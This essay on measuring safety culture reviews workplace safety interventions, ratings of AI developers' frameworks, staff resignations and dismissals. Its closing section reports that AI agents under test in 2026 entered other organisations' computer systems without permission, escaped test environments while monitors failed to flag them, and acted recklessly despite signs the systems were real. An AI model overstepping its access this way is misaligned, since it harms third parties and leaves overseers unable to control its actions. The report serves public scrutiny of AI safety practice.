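In *Modifying supervisory practices to improve subunit safety*, Zohar (2002) describes an experiment with 36 work groups in one company. Researchers repeatedly asked workers about their latest conversation with their supervisor. In half of the groups, they told the supervisor each week what share of these conversations had concerned safety, and they also gave the figures to the supervisor's boss. The share rose from 9% to about 58%. According to Beckel and colleagues, earplug use rose from 25% to 73% and was still that high five months later. Minor injuries fell in these groups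 and safety climate scores rose. Zohar's next paper reports no change in the control groups, but Beckel and colleagues say that injuries in those groups increased.

*The Use of Supervisory Practices as Leverage to Improve Safety Behavior* (Zohar and Luria, 2003) describes similar programmes at three more companies. At one, an oil refinery with 121 workers and 13 supervisors, observers checked whether workers grounded equipment and used spark-free tools, which is closer to process safety than wearing earplugs is. In the refining section, the share of conversations about safety rose from 35% to 50% during three months of feedback, then to about 70% in the four months after the feedback stopped. Workers' behaviour improved at all three companies. Zohar and Luria think managers had come to see safety as part of a supervisor's job. That may be right, but they compared each company only with its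 own past, so anything else that changed in those months could have contributed.

Zohar and Polachek (2014), in *Discourse-Based Intervention for Modifying Supervisory Communication as Leverage for Safety Climate*, used a stronger design because they assigned supervisors at random. The plant had 364 workers and 14 paired work groups, according to Zohar (2014). Researchers called seven to nine workers per supervisor and asked whether their last exchange with the supervisor had been about safety, speed or teamwork. Some supervisors got two private feedback sessions six weeks apart, while the others got none until the trial was over.

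Eight weeks after the programme, workers whose supervisors had received feedback reported a better safety climate, better teamwork and a lighter workload. Outside consultants also gave these workers' areas higher marks in a safety audit. These measures did not change in the control group. Workers in both groups reported behaving more safely, perhaps because researchers had been asking them all about safety. The audit is therefore more convincing than the workers' own reports.

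This is good evidence that supervisors can make a workplace safer by changing what they talk about, but weaker evidence that a better safety climate caused the improvement. A supervisor who talks more about machine guards may also get the guards repaired, which would improve the audit result whatever the workers thought. Still, the climate scores rose where an independent measure of safety improved and stayed flat where it did not, a match that few surveys can show.

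### Executives on the wards

Many hospitals have tried a simpler method, in which a senior executive visits a unit and asks staff what might harm patients. At least 200 hospitals had used these visits before anyone published an evaluation. In *The effect of executive walk rounds on nurse safety climate attitudes*, Thomas, Sexton and colleagues (2005) randomly chose 11 of 23 units at a Houston hospital to receive three visits, about four weeks apart. Executives promised not to hold staff responsible for anything staff revealed, and asked questions such as "Have we harmed any patients recently?" Staff raised 12 kinds of problem, and the hospital dealt with eight of them before it surveyed staff again.

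One to three months after the visits, there was no real difference in safety climate scores between nurses in the visited units (78.3 out of 100) and nurses in the other units (77.9). The paper nevertheless concludes that the visits have a positive effect on nurses who take part. It bases this on 85 nurses in the visited units who remembered attending a visit. They averaged 81.0, compared with 74.9 for the 198 nurses in the other units who said they had attended none.

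This comparison loses the benefit of randomisation. Units were chosen at random for visits, but attendance was not random, and nurses who already trusted management may have been more likely to attend. In the control units, nurses who said they had attended no visit scored three points below the average for all nurses there, which hints at this. Thomas and colleagues say they planned the comparison in advance, but the trial's entry in a public register, ISRCTN's *The effect of executive walkrounds on nurse safety climate attitudes* (2005), dates from after publication and so cannot confirm it.

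Of the nurses who attended the visits, 84% agreed that the hospital was doing more for patient safety than a year earlier, compared with 58% of those who did not attend. But about a third of each group agreed that staff frequently disregarded rules. The visits may have improved nurses' opinion of management more than they improved how staff worked.

Three visits may also be too few. In a later study summarised by AHRQ PSNet, an American government site on patient safety, only two of seven hospitals carried out their visits successfully. Climate scores rose in both, though hospitals organised enough to keep up such a programme may have been improving anyway. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn, 2018) reports a field experiment with a control group among 520 health care employees. The intervention combined visits with supervisor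 training and an online forum. Staff perceptions of safety climate improved, but it is not possible to tell which part was responsible.

### Union Pacific

On 28 June 2004 a Union Pacific freight train passed a red signal near Macdona, Texas, and hit another train. Chlorine escaped from a tank car and killed the conductor and two people in a nearby house. The company's San Antonio unit had three fatal accidents in about two years. In 2005 the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA), which regulates American railways, sponsored a programme there with three parts:

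- Workers observed each other with a checklist of safe and risky behaviour, then discussed what they had seen. They recorded no names.
- A committee of workers looked for causes behind the risky behaviour and asked managers to remove them.
- Managers learned to coach workers instead of relying on punishment.

The programme is famous for reducing risky behaviour by about 80% and derailments and other incidents by 81%. The Volpe Center, a government research body whose staff evaluated the programme, gives both figures on its website as results for the whole San Antonio unit. Beckel and colleagues repeat them without saying where in the unit they came from.

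The 81% comes from a single yard with 27 workers, according to the original evaluation, *Transformation of Safety Culture on the San Antonio Service Unit* (Zuschlag, Ranney and colleagues, 2012).

| Yard | Strength of the programme | Change in incident rate |
|---|---|---|
| Eagle Pass | Strong | −81% |
| San Antonio | Moderate | −32% |
| Laredo | Weak, and begun late | No significant change |

Eagle Pass had only three incidents after the programme began, so the true fall could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 95%. Incidents fell most where the programme was strongest, which is encouraging. But Eagle Pass got new local leaders at the same time, and the company made extensive repairs to the yard, partly at the request of the workers' committee.

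Across the whole San Antonio unit, yard incidents did not fall significantly. Comparisons with three neighbouring units gave mixed results. San Antonio did better than Houston and Livonia, which had started similar programmes, although one Livonia yard with a thorough programme had a fall like the one at Eagle Pass. San Antonio did no better than Fort Worth, which had new managers but no such programme. Injuries fell at about the same rate in all four units.

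The 80% fall in risky behaviour was measured by workers observing each other. Zuschlag and colleagues checked the observers with test videos and found that they had become stricter with experience, so growing leniency can't explain the fall. But people tend to behave better while a colleague with a checklist is watching. In managers' own tests of whether crews followed the rules, failures dropped in the first year of the programme, then rose again for every category of rule. The evaluators distrust these tests because managers choose where to look and may have become better at finding weak spots.

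The most persuasive result is a fall in the rate at which train drivers lost their certification for passing red signals, speeding or entering a main line without authority. This rate fell by 79% in San Antonio over two years and did not fall in the other three units. San Antonio's rate for offences that the programme did not address, such as drug use, did not fall either. A company-wide change, such as the harsher penalties that Union Pacific introduced in 2006, would not produce this pattern. The memory of Macdona might have produced it, since a disaster at a red signal nearby would make local drivers more careful about such signals.

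The questionnaires showed almost none of this change. Workers' ratings of relations with management rose from 2.65 to 2.88 out of 5, still on the unfavourable side, and two scales meant to measure safety norms did not change. Zuschlag and colleagues blame the scales, because one was unreliable and scores on the other were near the maximum from the start. If they are right, a survey can miss a large improvement in a railway's safety. Otherwise, crews changed their behaviour but not their beliefs, which Reason would recommend as a first step.

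### What people have tried for each trait

Beckel and colleagues reviewed studies from 2001 to 2025 for the Federal Aviation Administration and sorted them by the IAEA's ten traits. The table gives one example for each trait.

| Trait | What people tried | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Leader responsibility | Half a day of safety leadership training for health care managers | Staff rated safety climate higher than where managers had no training, but not significantly higher than where they had general leadership training |
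| Individual responsibility | Training nursing home supervisors to support employees' family lives | Staff followed safety rules better after six months, but not after 12 |
| Communication | Feedback to construction foremen on their daily conversations | More talk about safety and safer sites |
| Respectful work environment | A charter and conflict training in two operating theatres | Survey scores for respect rose by at least 20% |
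| Raising concerns | Video messages from senior hospital staff in support of speaking up | Attitudes and behaviour improved; education alone often failed |
| Problem identification and resolution | Compulsory reports of near misses at two industrial plants | More reports and fewer lost-time injuries at one plant, no improvement at the other |
| Continuous learning | One-day workshops at a nuclear processing plant | Attitudes changed only among leaders and better-paid staff |
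| Work planning | Structured planning meetings on Swedish building sites | Safety climate got worse, while it improved at comparison sites |
| Questioning attitude | No studies found | |
| Decision-making | No studies found | |

The two empty rows matter because NASA's managers failed at these things when they dealt with the foam. The gap may exist partly because relevant studies use different terms. The reviewers searched for the names of the traits together with phrases such as "safety culture intervention", and kept only peer-reviewed work. For decades, airlines have trained junior pilots to challenge their captains, but they usually call this training crew resource management.

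Beckel and colleagues conclude that programmes work best when they combine several methods, involve employees and have visibly committed leaders. The advice is sensible, but much of it rests on explanations that people gave after they knew the result. The passenger railway Amtrak ran a programme similar to Union Pacific's, which failed, and the reviewers partly blame the exclusion of managers from Amtrak's steering committee. On the Swedish building sites, they point to recent layoffs and changes of management. Almost any failed programme will have some such flaw. To show that leaders' commitment matters, researchers would have to rate it before a programme starts and then see whether the rating predicts success.

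### Why the published results probably look too good

Most of these studies end too soon to show that a culture has changed. Zohar and Polachek collected their last answers eight weeks after the programme, and the Houston hospital surveyed its nurses within three months. The gain in the nursing homes had disappeared by the end of a year, which suggests that other early gains may fade too. The Union Pacific study was unusually long at two years, but it covered the yards for only about one.

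The places that try these programmes are also unusual. San Antonio had new union and company leaders who wanted to cooperate, and many new workers who had not yet picked up the railway's habits. Zuschlag and colleagues warn that other sites would need a similar willingness to cooperate. A regulator that ordered the same programme at a hostile company should expect less improvement. Companies also tend to start a programme after an exceptionally bad period, so the next few years would probably be better whatever they did.

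Beckel and colleagues add that journals are more likely to publish successes, and that companies may keep their results private. This selective publication matters more when each study measures many outcomes. If 100 companies tried a worthless programme and each measured ten unrelated outcomes, about 22 would find at least one statistically significant improvement by chance. Someone who read only those 22 reports would think the programme worked.

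### Learning the right answers

A programme also teaches staff which survey answers their company wants. After months of meetings about speaking up, an employee knows they are expected to agree with "I feel free to raise concerns", whether or not it is true. Zohar's earplug counts and the drivers' lost certifications are useful partly because nobody can improve them by changing a survey answer.

After another railway's train derailed at East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) began to assess safety culture at all the largest American railways. It started at Union Pacific on 4 April 2024 but stopped about three weeks later because it found that employees across the company had been coached on what to say, according to a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024). The union article SMART-TD's *Union Pacific corrupts FRA safety survey* quotes the regulator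 as saying that workers feared retaliation. Workers also had to tell their supervisor if they took part.

The company called the coaching a mistake by one employee, according to Trains' *FRA halts safety culture assessment of Union Pacific, citing coaching of workers*. It also said that only one department was involved, The Independent reported. The regulator said the reports of coaching came from across the network and from many kinds of worker. The coaching happened about 16 years after the San Antonio pilot, so it is poor evidence about whether the pilot worked, but it counts against the evaluators' hope that the pilot had begun to transform the whole company. If nobody had reported the coaching, the regulator might have recorded the rehearsed answers as signs of a healthy safety culture.

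## AI developers judged by their published documents

Employees can rehearse their answers to a survey, and a company's lawyers can spend months on the wording of a policy. Published documents are nevertheless the easiest evidence to get about frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Outsiders can usually look for three kinds:

- A safety framework is the kind of policy on severe risks that California now requires large developers to publish.
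- A model report, often called a model card or system card, describes the tests the developer ran on a particular model.
- A whistleblowing policy tells staff how to raise a concern and how the company will protect them.

Comparing an AI developer's safety framework with its model reports can reveal broken promises, because the framework contains commitments and the reports are closer to a record of what the developer did. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which committed in its framework to share test results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model report.

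### How a sentence earns a score

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish one. Their 65 criteria come mostly from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. A framework gets 0% on a criterion it does not mention and 100% if it meets the highest possible standard, and its total is a weighted average of these scores. Anthropic came first with 34% and OpenAI second with 33%, while the median was 18%.

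Three criteria concern culture:

- For "tone from the top", raters look for language that shows a strong commitment to managing risk.
- For "risk culture", they look for a commitment to build one, or for components such as training and safety drills.
- For "speak-up culture", they look for clear whistleblowing procedures and a commitment to keep staff speaking up.

These three criteria together make up 10% of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. A company that went from zero to full marks on all three would therefore raise its total score by only 2.5 points, or about 0.8 for each criterion.

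xAI scored 50% on risk culture for a line about surveying employees "for their views and projections of important future developments in AI". Such a survey would record how quickly staff expect models to improve, which has little to do with whether they feel safe raising a concern. The line appears in a list of information that xAI "may publish". Under the study's scoring guide, 50% means evidence of partial implementation, and words like "may" should lower the score, so xAI's 50% looks generous.

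Anthropic also scored 50%, for compulsory training in information security. The chip maker NVIDIA had the highest score, 75%, for promising to build awareness of risk into engineers' daily work, interview engineering teams about early warning signs and hold regular safety drills. The drills are probably the best evidence of the three, because an auditor could check whether they took place.

On speaking up, xAI earned 75% for two sentences. One lets employees report breaches of the framework anonymously, with protection from retaliation. The other protects those who warn the government of an imminent threat to the public. Anthropic earned 90% for more detail:

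- Staff can anonymously notify the executive responsible for the policy.
- Reports about that executive can go to the board.
- The company promises not to use non-disparagement agreements that would discourage staff from raising safety concerns in public.

Anthropic's route for reporting concerns to the board is meant to avoid the conflict of interest found at Boeing, where managers might investigate reports from their own staff. But the score reflects only whether the rule is written down. Boeing would probably have scored well on these criteria in 2023, even though its employees distrusted its reporting portal.

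Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, because they read only the frameworks, a company with good habits can score below one with bad habits if its document is less thorough. They reply that companies ought to document these practices publicly. That is a good reason to want better frameworks, but it doesn't make the scores a measure of culture.

### The AI Safety Index

The best-known scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, draws on more than frameworks. The institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes it twice a year. The newest edition, from July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including risk assessment, current harms and governance.

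Institute staff gathered documents, test results and news reports up to 3 June 2026. They also sent each company 35 questions, 16 of them about whistleblowing. Seven outside experts, most of them professors, then graded companies in the domains they knew best, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The Institute converted the letter grades to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

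| Company | Overall, July 2026 | Overall, December 2025 | Governance, July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B | Yes |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai (China) | D- (0.88) | D | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | D- (0.87) | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | No |
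| DeepSeek (China) | F (0.47) | D | F | No |
| Mistral (France) | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | No |

Small changes in these grades mean very little. OpenAI's score is 0.02 short of a C+, and one passage of the Institute's report still gives it a C+. If one of four experts grading a domain raised OpenAI from a C to a B, its score for that domain would rise by 0.25 and its overall score by 0.04, which would restore the C+.

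The measure also changed. The previous edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), covered eight companies. In 2026 the Institute added Mistral, a new expert and two indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Five companies answered the survey for the December edition, which the Institute's *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) called "a win for transparency". In 2026 xAI did not answer, for the first time since the first edition. Answering is one of the ten indicators of information sharing, so xAI's fall may be partly due to not answering. Another of the ten is whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could reject that policy and still take danger seriously.

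Three of the four governance indicators are about whistleblowing, but only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a policy on it. Even the best policies score at or near zero on how the company will investigate a report and check that the reporting system works. This is a serious gap because staff have little reason to report a problem if they expect nothing to happen.

The experts also consider how companies have treated people who spoke up. Meta's policy was reasonable on paper, but they marked Meta down because it had enforced a non-disparagement agreement. This makes the Index a better guide to culture than frameworks alone, though the Future of Life Institute concedes that its method "may undervalue crucial but hard-to-measure factors such as safety culture".

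Five companies appear in both ratings. The table compares their culture scores from Stelling and colleagues with their governance grades in the Index.

| Company | Tone from the top | Risk culture | Speaking up | Average for culture | Governance grade in the Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% | 90% | 63% | B |
| xAI | 50% | 50% | 75% | 58% | F |
| OpenAI | 25% | 10% | 25% | 20% | C |
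| Google DeepMind | 10% | 25% | 0% | 12% | C- |
| Meta | 10% | 0% | 0% | 3% | D+ |

Both ratings put the four companies other than xAI in the same order, but xAI comes second in one and last in the other. The ratings cover different periods, and the Index's governance grade also depends on a company's legal structure, so they need not agree exactly. Still, xAI got 75% for speaking up based on two sentences, while OpenAI got 25% despite publishing a whole policy. The Index's experts, who could look beyond the framework, found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team.

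### Chinese and Western developers

The three Chinese companies in the Index came fifth, sixth and eighth. The Future of Life Institute had cautioned in the Index's summer 2025 edition that it scores companies on norms such as self-governance and information-sharing, which are "far less prominent" in Chinese corporate culture.

The 2026 edition explains that American developers often make voluntary promises, while Chinese ones often follow government standards, some of which are still drafts. The Institute says it isn't obvious which of these a company is more likely to respect. One Chinese standard for generative AI is officially a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge whether a company has met its legal duties. Penalties under national law can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover. A developer that follows the standard closely may see no point in writing its own framework.

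The number of published frameworks may therefore be a much better indicator of caution in California than in Beijing. This is the same problem of measurement equivalence that questionnaires have. The Institute tries to reduce it by giving its experts a summary of the relevant Chinese rules, but each expert has to decide how much credit a company deserves for obeying them.

Differences in law do not fully excuse low grades, however. The Institute found no binding national rules in China that explicitly address the most severe risks from frontier AI, so a developer that only obeys the law may have no plan for them. The experts called this approach "complete passivity". Low grades are also not limited to Chinese companies, since Mistral, a French company, came last.

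Missing evidence makes the comparison harder still. Some experts found "not much to evaluate" in the governance of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation there. The Institute relies partly on investigative journalism to find retaliation, so a lack of reports is weak evidence about a company that few journalists investigate. It is probably fairer to compare Chinese developers with each other. Among them, Z.ai looks best, since the experts found it more transparent than the other two and it was the only one to answer the survey.

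### Europe's "healthy risk culture"

The European Union's code of practice asks about culture directly. Companies that sign the safety chapter, European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), agree in Measure 8.3 to promote a healthy risk culture. Besides the anonymous staff surveys already mentioned, the code gives several examples of what this looks like, which ASIS International, an association of security professionals, summarises:

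- Leaders set the tone.
- Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff have enough independence to assess a model's risks without bias.
- Staff use the internal reporting channels, and the company responds appropriately.

The last example is a better test than anything in a framework because a company cannot meet it by careful drafting. An official checking it would need the company's log of reports and what it did about each one. Even then, a short log would be as ambiguous as any other low count of reports. The list also gives examples, not thresholds, so a company might choose whichever is easiest to show, such as a message from its chief executive.

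*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the measure on culture. Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are not on the list. Companies that do not sign can show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act.

Mistral is on the list of signatories, but it came last in the Index and has published no framework, which counts against treating signatures as evidence of safety culture. However, the safety chapter requires developers of the most advanced models to give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office, not to the public. If the chapter covers Mistral's models, the company may have a framework that the Index's experts did not see.

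Developers of general-purpose models have had to comply with the EU AI Act since 2 August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to request information, access models and recall them, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission enforces the Act, not the code, so a poor risk culture alone would probably not bring a penalty. But if officials requested information on staff surveys and reporting logs, they would have far better evidence than any public rater.

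### Do ratings make companies safer?

The strongest argument for public ratings is that anyone can check them. Stelling and colleagues published their reasoning for all 780 of their scores, with the passages they relied on, so a reader who thinks xAI's score of 50% is too high can see how they reached it. People outside the American nuclear industry cannot check INPO's grades in this way.

Raters who return to the same documents can also spot changes in wording. In February 2025 xAI committed to notify law enforcement immediately if it learned of an imminent threat of serious harm. By August it said only that it "may" do so if it decided this was warranted. Google DeepMind first named three internal councils that oversaw its framework, but later referred instead to an "appropriate governance function". NASA's paperwork softened in a similar way before the Columbia accident, though softer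 wording does not prove that a company has become less careful.

Ratings may also put pressure on companies, which is an aim of the Future of Life Institute's Index. Stelling and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects whom they can hire. So far the results are mixed. Meta rose two places in the July 2026 Index, and its framework became more detailed. But the experts also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development on their own if the risks grew too great. Axios put that finding in its headline, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Three earlier editions of the Index had not prevented the retreat, although it might have gone further without them.

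Pressure to score well can also lead companies to improve their documents without changing how they work. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a company which matched the best-scoring framework on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. A company could reach that score by copying text from other companies' frameworks, although Stelling and colleagues take the figure as a sign that better practice is feasible. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers has the best score. Stelling and colleagues suggest that such companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

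California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, which gives developers a reason to word their frameworks vaguely. Vaguer wording could lower a company's score even if its behaviour hasn't changed. The law also makes a firm promise better evidence than it used to be, because breaking one can lead to a fine.

The scores also depend on very few people. At SaferAI, one researcher made the first assessment of governance, and others reviewed it until few disagreements remained. This should remove careless errors, but it doesn't show whether a separate team would have reached similar scores. SaferAI disclosed that it had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third, but a rater is likely to approve of a document that follows the rater's own advice.

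A more basic problem is that neither rating comes with evidence that high-scoring companies go on to cause less harm. Stelling and colleagues say that closing the gap between the median and the best frameworks could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Testing that assumption would be very hard. With only nine companies in the Index, a correlation between grades and later harm would have to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Measuring harm by counting disclosed incidents would also make the most candid developers look worse.

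Raters could start with an easier test of whether high-scoring companies are more likely to keep their written promises, such as publishing a model report when they release a model.

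## AI developers judged by staff accounts and incidents

David Robinson led the writing of OpenAI's model reports, so he could see better than most people whether the company kept its written promises. In October 2026 he announced that he had resigned, and said OpenAI was not careful enough. Accounts like his, and the incidents that companies disclose, show much more about daily practice than a published policy does. But only a few people decide to speak, and companies partly control what the public learns.

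### The warnings of 2024

Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on making AI systems act as people intend, resigned in May 2024. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reports his criticism of the company's safety culture.

A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop using contracts that forbid criticism over risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board and regulators, and not to punish people who go public after other channels have failed. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and already had an anonymous hotline. Six of the 13, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, withheld their names, probably because they expected trouble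 if they signed openly.

One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, told Fortune (2024) about a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish research on the risks of highly capable AI. OpenAI did not comment. According to techyes' *Openai safety concerns agi*, another employee told The Washington Post anonymously that the company had planned a launch party before it knew whether the launch was safe. OpenAI said it had cut no corners. The account of the party is more useful because someone could check the date on the invitation.

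### Two resignations

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years doing research there and at OpenAI, and wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to superintelligence, according to Associated Press' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). He had worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Someone in that job sees how hard a company is pushing to make its models more capable, but may know much less about what its safety testers find or its board discusses.

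Anthropic's leaders did not deny the charge. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes the chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The companies' spokespeople were more defensive. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), Anthropic's spokesperson said the company had called for regulation for several years, and OpenAI's said it had recently paused training of its most advanced models.

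Chief executives very rarely agree with an employee who has just accused the company of recklessness. One explanation is self-interest. Experts and analysts told the Associated Press that both companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules while they needed money from investors. Another is that Anthropic's staff really can say what they think, far more freely than NASA's engineers could in 2003. Several Anthropic employees endorsed Coxon's warning while still working there.

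But speaking up is supposed to change what an organisation does. If a researcher, a team leader and the chief executive all say their work is extremely dangerous, but it continues at much the same pace, the company has what Reason called a reporting culture without much of a learning culture. Anthropic's defence is that a careful leading company can make its rivals compete on safety. That may be true, but it is an argument about the whole industry, and it would justify continuing almost regardless of what staff reported.

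David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches (The News International, *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*, 2026). In an essay for The Atlantic on 3 October, he described his colleagues as smart and hard-working but wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without the care he thinks it needs. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error", a method whose failures grow more serious as the models improve. He later told NPR that the culture was "broken" (Simon, *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, 2026).

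Robinson wants AI developers to work like nuclear plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster. According to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

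Few people were better placed to compare one OpenAI launch with another. Robinson had also led the drafting of the company's current safety framework, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese report that translates parts of the essay. He was therefore criticising a system that he had helped to build, which makes the criticism more credible. The same report gives two of his details:

- He had never, to his knowledge, met a colleague with practical experience of keeping aircraft safe or reactors from melting down.
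- When a model escaped its test environment for a second time, an alarm sounded but did not stop it. Someone ended the training run by hand two and a half hours later.

Robinson can describe only the people he met, but OpenAI could answer the point about experience by publishing how many of its staff come from such industries.

OpenAI does not always put launches first, however. In the week of his essay, it shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed the company's own safety tests. But NASA also grounded its shuttles for obvious faults while it tolerated the foam, so one shelved launch does not show how OpenAI treats less obvious problems.

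### Three dismissals

On 1 October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the decision had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It also reports Balesni's belief that the company dismissed them for putting safety before its near-term interests.

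Korbak had dealt with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and that OpenAI had brought in to investigate a serious incident. He wrote that OpenAI said it dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR but gave no details, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni worked with other companies on preserving people's ability to monitor AI systems. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the three said Balesni had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything.

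Outsiders can't tell who is right, and both accounts could be partly true. Reason's approach to just culture suggests asking whether the policy said clearly what staff could tell an evaluator, whether Korbak could have done his job without breaking the policy, and whether OpenAI dismisses people who share equally sensitive details for other purposes, such as impressing an investor. The company has not published enough to answer any of these questions.

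The dismissals affect colleagues regardless of who is right. An OpenAI employee about to talk to an outside evaluator now knows that someone lost a job after doing so. The three researchers say they fear that the company's messages about their dismissal have already made people less willing to disagree openly. If the dismissals were justified, OpenAI had a strong reason to explain the rule in enough detail for everyone else to know what it prohibits.

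### Unease in numbers

In February 2026 at least four prominent people left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI within a week, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One of them, Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, warned in a two-page letter that "the world is in peril". The reasons for leaving varied, and Sharma's letter about the state of the world was only indirectly about Anthropic.

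*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports, citing three former employees and two people familiar with the company, that Anthropic has at times struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture as it has grown to more than 5,000 employees. Anthropic said it remained true to its vision of putting "safety and humans at the center". The account is plausible, since most early staff came from the AI safety community and a company can't hire 5,000 people from a field that small. But early employees often think their company was better when it was small.

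Axios reported in November 2026 that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Axios did not say how many employees held this view. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company did not make it safe.

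The closest thing to a count of staff opinion is a petition. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that more than 1,000 people, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed a call for "pacing the frontier". Even if 1,000 signatories had all worked at Anthropic, they would have been at most a fifth of its staff. A petition is also a poor substitute for a survey, because nobody knows whether those who didn't sign disagreed, were afraid to sign or never saw the petition. An anonymous survey with a high response rate would answer much of this, despite the faults of questionnaires.

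Curi also describes how much influence researchers have. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI told her that it has a lot of internal debate and welcomes it. The dismissals suggest that this debate has limits, though the company would say that they were about confidentiality.

### Agents that left their tests

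In 2026 four developers disclosed that AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had entered other organisations' computer systems without permission.

| Developer | Systems the agents entered | How it came out |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and a second company | Hugging Face reported an attack in July, and OpenAI then said its agents were responsible |
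| OpenAI | An Australian government health data portal | The breach was in June, and the government heard of it in September |
| Anthropic | Three companies, then a further incident | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | One company | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Three companies | Google confirmed it in September |

The entries for Meta and Google come from CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

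The failures were similar. OpenAI said it had deliberately left its safeguards off during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and its own report showed that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, according to Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*. Anthropic's models were running without the safety monitoring that it uses on public versions. There is a good reason to test a model this way, since testers want to know what it could do if someone removed its safeguards. But then the barriers around the test have to hold, and they did not. (The Chernobyl reactor also exploded during a test.)

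When four competitors have similar accidents within a few months, the cause is probably an industry-wide habit rather than one careless team. The Baker panel reasoned this way when it found similar problems at all five of BP's American refineries. OpenAI's case is more worrying in one respect, because it disclosed another escape in September, after tightening its security.

Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, adds in Gioino's article that if developers run models internally without the usual safeguards, the tests they publish before a release may not represent how they have used the model. Even a careful reader of a model report would have no way of knowing this.

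The same disclosures are also evidence of candour. OpenAI admitted in a published technical report that its monitoring had failed, and it let METR investigate and publish. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the company's models behaved recklessly in four incidents and ignored signs that the systems were real. Anthropic could have blamed the incidents entirely on a configuration mistake, which had connected the models to the internet when testers had told them they were in a simulation.

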